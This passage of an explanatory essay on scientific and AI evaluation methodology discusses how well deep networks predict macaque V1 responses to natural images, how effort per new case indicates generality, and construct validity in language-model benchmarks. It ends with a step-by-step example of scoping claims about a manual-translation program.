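This dispute is mostly about how to discover mechanisms. Rust and Movshon agreed with Olshausen that a model must eventually predict responses to natural scenes. A researcher can be right to use simple stimuli to find out how a neuron works, but still need natural scenes to estimate how much of its behaviour a model explains.

### Predicting responses to photographs

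More recent models do better on natural images. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (2019), Cadena, Denfield and colleagues showed two monkeys 1,450 photographs, along with textures generated from them, for 60 milliseconds each. They put the same images through VGG-19, a network already trained to label photographs, and predicted each neuron's response from a weighted combination of one layer's outputs.

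The fifth of the network's sixteen layers worked best. On images not used for fitting, it predicted 51.6% of the variation that a model could in principle explain, compared with 31% for the first layer. The network also did better than older models built from edge-like filters. The best predictions required at least four nonlinear processing steps, while a simple cell in the classical model has one.

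Olshausen's 30–40% and the later 51.6% can't be compared directly, because a neuron responds slightly differently each time an animal sees the same picture. If 60% of the variation is random, a perfect model can explain only 40% of the total, which is 100% of what can be explained. Pospisil and Bair (2021), in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, warn that this noise biases the usual measure of fit. Part of the apparent improvement could therefore come from a change in how researchers calculate the percentage.

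Cadena and colleagues also left out some neurons. Of the 262 they recorded, they analysed the 166 whose responses depended reliably enough on the images. This is reasonable when comparing models, but it changes what the percentage covers. Counting the excluded neurons as unexplained, as Olshausen's method would, lowers the figure to about 33% across all the recorded neurons. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* continues the practice, analysing 14,504 of the 29,608 neurons recorded in mice.

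The monkey recordings later provided a partial test of Rust and Movshon's argument. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* describes adding one known gain control to a simpler model. The gain control divides a neuron's response by a measure of other neurons' activity, and adding it closed about half of the gap between the simpler model and the best network. A mechanism that researchers had studied with artificial stimuli explained much of the simpler model's failure on photographs. Other known mechanisms might explain the rest, but this experiment does not show that they do.

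Predictions have continued to improve. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* reports a gain of about 30% over the previous best model on explainable variation. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) tested a model on kinds of stimuli that were absent from its training, which is better evidence of generality than a higher score on more photographs. But a model can predict a neuron's response without revealing the mechanism, which is what Rust and Movshon wanted to know.

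Hubel and Wiesel's finding that many neurons in V1 respond to edges still holds, but later work undermined the larger claim that responding to edges is most of what V1 does. In *20 Years of Learning About Vision*, Olshausen judged that perhaps the most important advance of the period was a deeper appreciation of how large the problem is.

### Effort per new case

A random sample measures coverage at one moment, but the work each further case takes is evidence about how coverage will grow. In an invented example, two groups write rules for translating Russian. Each works through 5,000 random sentences in batches of 1,000, adding rules until its program translates the whole batch correctly.

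| Batch of 1,000 sentences | Rules added by group A | Rules added by group B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 200 |
| Second | 90 | 190 |
| Third | 45 | 205 |
| Fourth | 20 | 210 |
| Fifth | 10 | 220 |

Both programs can now translate all 5,000 sentences, and they had about the same number of rules after the first batch. But if these trends continue, group A will need ten new rules or fewer for the next thousand sentences, while group B will need more than 220. If each new rule fixes about one sentence, A's program will get about 99% of the next batch right before anyone changes it, and B's will get about 78%.

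If each new sentence takes less effort to cover, that suggests the rules capture something the sentences have in common. Constant or rising effort suggests that the rules are a list of exceptions, though effort can also rise because new rules interfere with old ones, as they would have with the codes in the 1954 program. Dostert's forecast of 100 rules for 20,000 words assumed that effort would fall.

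Guzman's program for grouping the regions of a drawing needed new rules almost continually, like group B's. The genetic code is an extreme case of the other kind, because biologists who applied the table from *E. coli* to frogs and guinea pigs had almost nothing to add.

For systems that learn from data, the number of training examples can take the place of the number of rules. When Cadena and colleagues reused the object-recognition network, they reached its best performance with as little as 20% of their recordings. A network they trained from scratch on the neurons' responses needed all the recordings to do similarly well. This suggests that the features the first network had learned from photographs were fairly general, since adapting them to neurons took little extra data.

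The measure can mislead if people do the easy cases first, because effort will then rise even when the method is general. Choosing batches at random avoids this. If the group counts hours instead of rules, effort may fall only because the programmers are getting faster. The trend also applies only to the kind of text the batches came from, so a falling curve for news reports gives little reason to expect the same for poetry. A falling curve also doesn't have to reach zero. If Russian has enough rare idioms, Group A might need ten new rules for every thousand sentences indefinitely.

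### Whether a test measures what it claims to

All these calculations assume that the test cases belong to the domain the claim is about. This is harder to check for an ability such as reasoning than for a list of neurons. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test score is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure.

*How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, an essay on the website Meaningness, illustrates the problem with an imaginary 1950s advertisement for an automatic dishwasher. The ad shows a pile of dirty dishes and then a stack of clean ones. A viewer who had never heard of a dishwasher might assume that a robot had washed them by hand and could also make the beds. The machine gets glasses cleaner than most people do, but a person still has to pick up the greasy plates and load them, which would be the hardest part for a robot. Both the machine's part and the whole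 job can be called "washing the dishes", so the difference is easy to miss.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well tests of language models deal with this problem. They searched more than 46,000 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each benchmark, 29 experts recorded what its authors claimed to measure, how they measured it, and what evidence they gave.

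| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it is measuring | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compares the models with people | 32.4% |
| Chooses at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Reports uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Chooses all its items at random | 7.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions were of contested ideas, such as harmlessness, and fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. About 39% of benchmarks took some or all of their items from material that happened to be available. Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with AIME, a mathematics contest for school pupils that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score does not predict its performance with larger numbers.

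The figure for random sampling matters most for estimating coverage because the 60-case calculation requires a random sample. About nine in ten benchmarks lack one, so for them the calculation cannot support a claim about anything beyond the test items, however many there are.

The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and when second reviewers checked 46 of the papers, they agreed only moderately with the first. A benchmark can also be valid even if its authors gave no evidence that it is. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid for school mathematics, but they wanted more clarity where people treat its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

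One way to get such evidence is to compare benchmarks with each other. If two of them measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other (*convergent validity*). The two should also agree with each other more than they agree with tests of something else (*discriminant validity*). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) expresses this with a latent factor model, which in its simplest form is

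$$x_i = \lambda_i f + e_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a model's score on test $i$, $f$ is the unobserved ability, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the test reflects that ability, and $e_i$ is everything else that affects the score. If the scores are standardized and the errors are independent, the correlation between two tests is $\lambda_1\lambda_2$. For example, if $\lambda_1 = 0.9$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.8$, the correlation is 0.72.

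Newer and larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so even tests of different subjects can correlate highly. If the mathematics tests also have a correlation of 0.72 with a history test, their correlation with each other is little evidence that they measure mathematics in particular.

### From a result to a claim

Suppose a group has a program that translates one manufacturer's washing-machine manuals from English into French, and wants to know how much it can claim. It could proceed in this order:

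1. Name the domain before testing. The group might choose current manuals for household appliances. "Translation" would be too broad, because it has no practical way to sample everything that people translate.

2. Sample the domain at random. The group could take 300 sentences from 100 manuals by many manufacturers, with three from each manual because sentences in the same manual resemble each other.

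3. Let outsiders choose cases. Translators at another company could draw the random sample and then add sentences that they expect the program to get wrong. The group should report these separately, since they do not show how often the program fails in ordinary use.

4. Include the suspected bottleneck. The French for "it" depends on the gender of a noun that may be several sentences back. If 5% of sentences have this problem, a random sample of 300 will contain only about 15, so the outsiders should collect perhaps 100 more.

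5. Predict the results in advance. If the group believes that its program keeps track of earlier nouns, it should predict a high score on the "it" sentences and a much lower one when it switches that part of the program off. Meaningness complains that many AI papers report only that a system got some percentage right, without a hypothesis about why. Testing variants of the program on variants of the task shows whether the explanation is correct, and a correct explanation gives some reason to expect success on cases nobody has tried.

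6. Compare the program with a simple lookup baseline. This could be a program that finds the most similar sentence in the old manuals and prints its stored translation. If the baseline gets 80% right and the new program gets 84%, most of the success probably comes from how repetitive manuals are. If the baseline gets 40%, the new program is doing something that lookup cannot.

7. Word the claim to match the evidence. Suppose translators accept 84% of the random sentences, with a margin of error of about four points, and 52% of the sentences with a difficult "it", while the baseline gets 40% of the random ones. The group can then say that its program correctly translates about five in six sentences from current appliance manuals, roughly twice as many as lookup, and about half of those that depend on an earlier noun. If a newspaper shortens this to "program translates most sentences in appliance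 manuals", the headline is still true. "Program masters French" would need a new sample, starting again from the first step.
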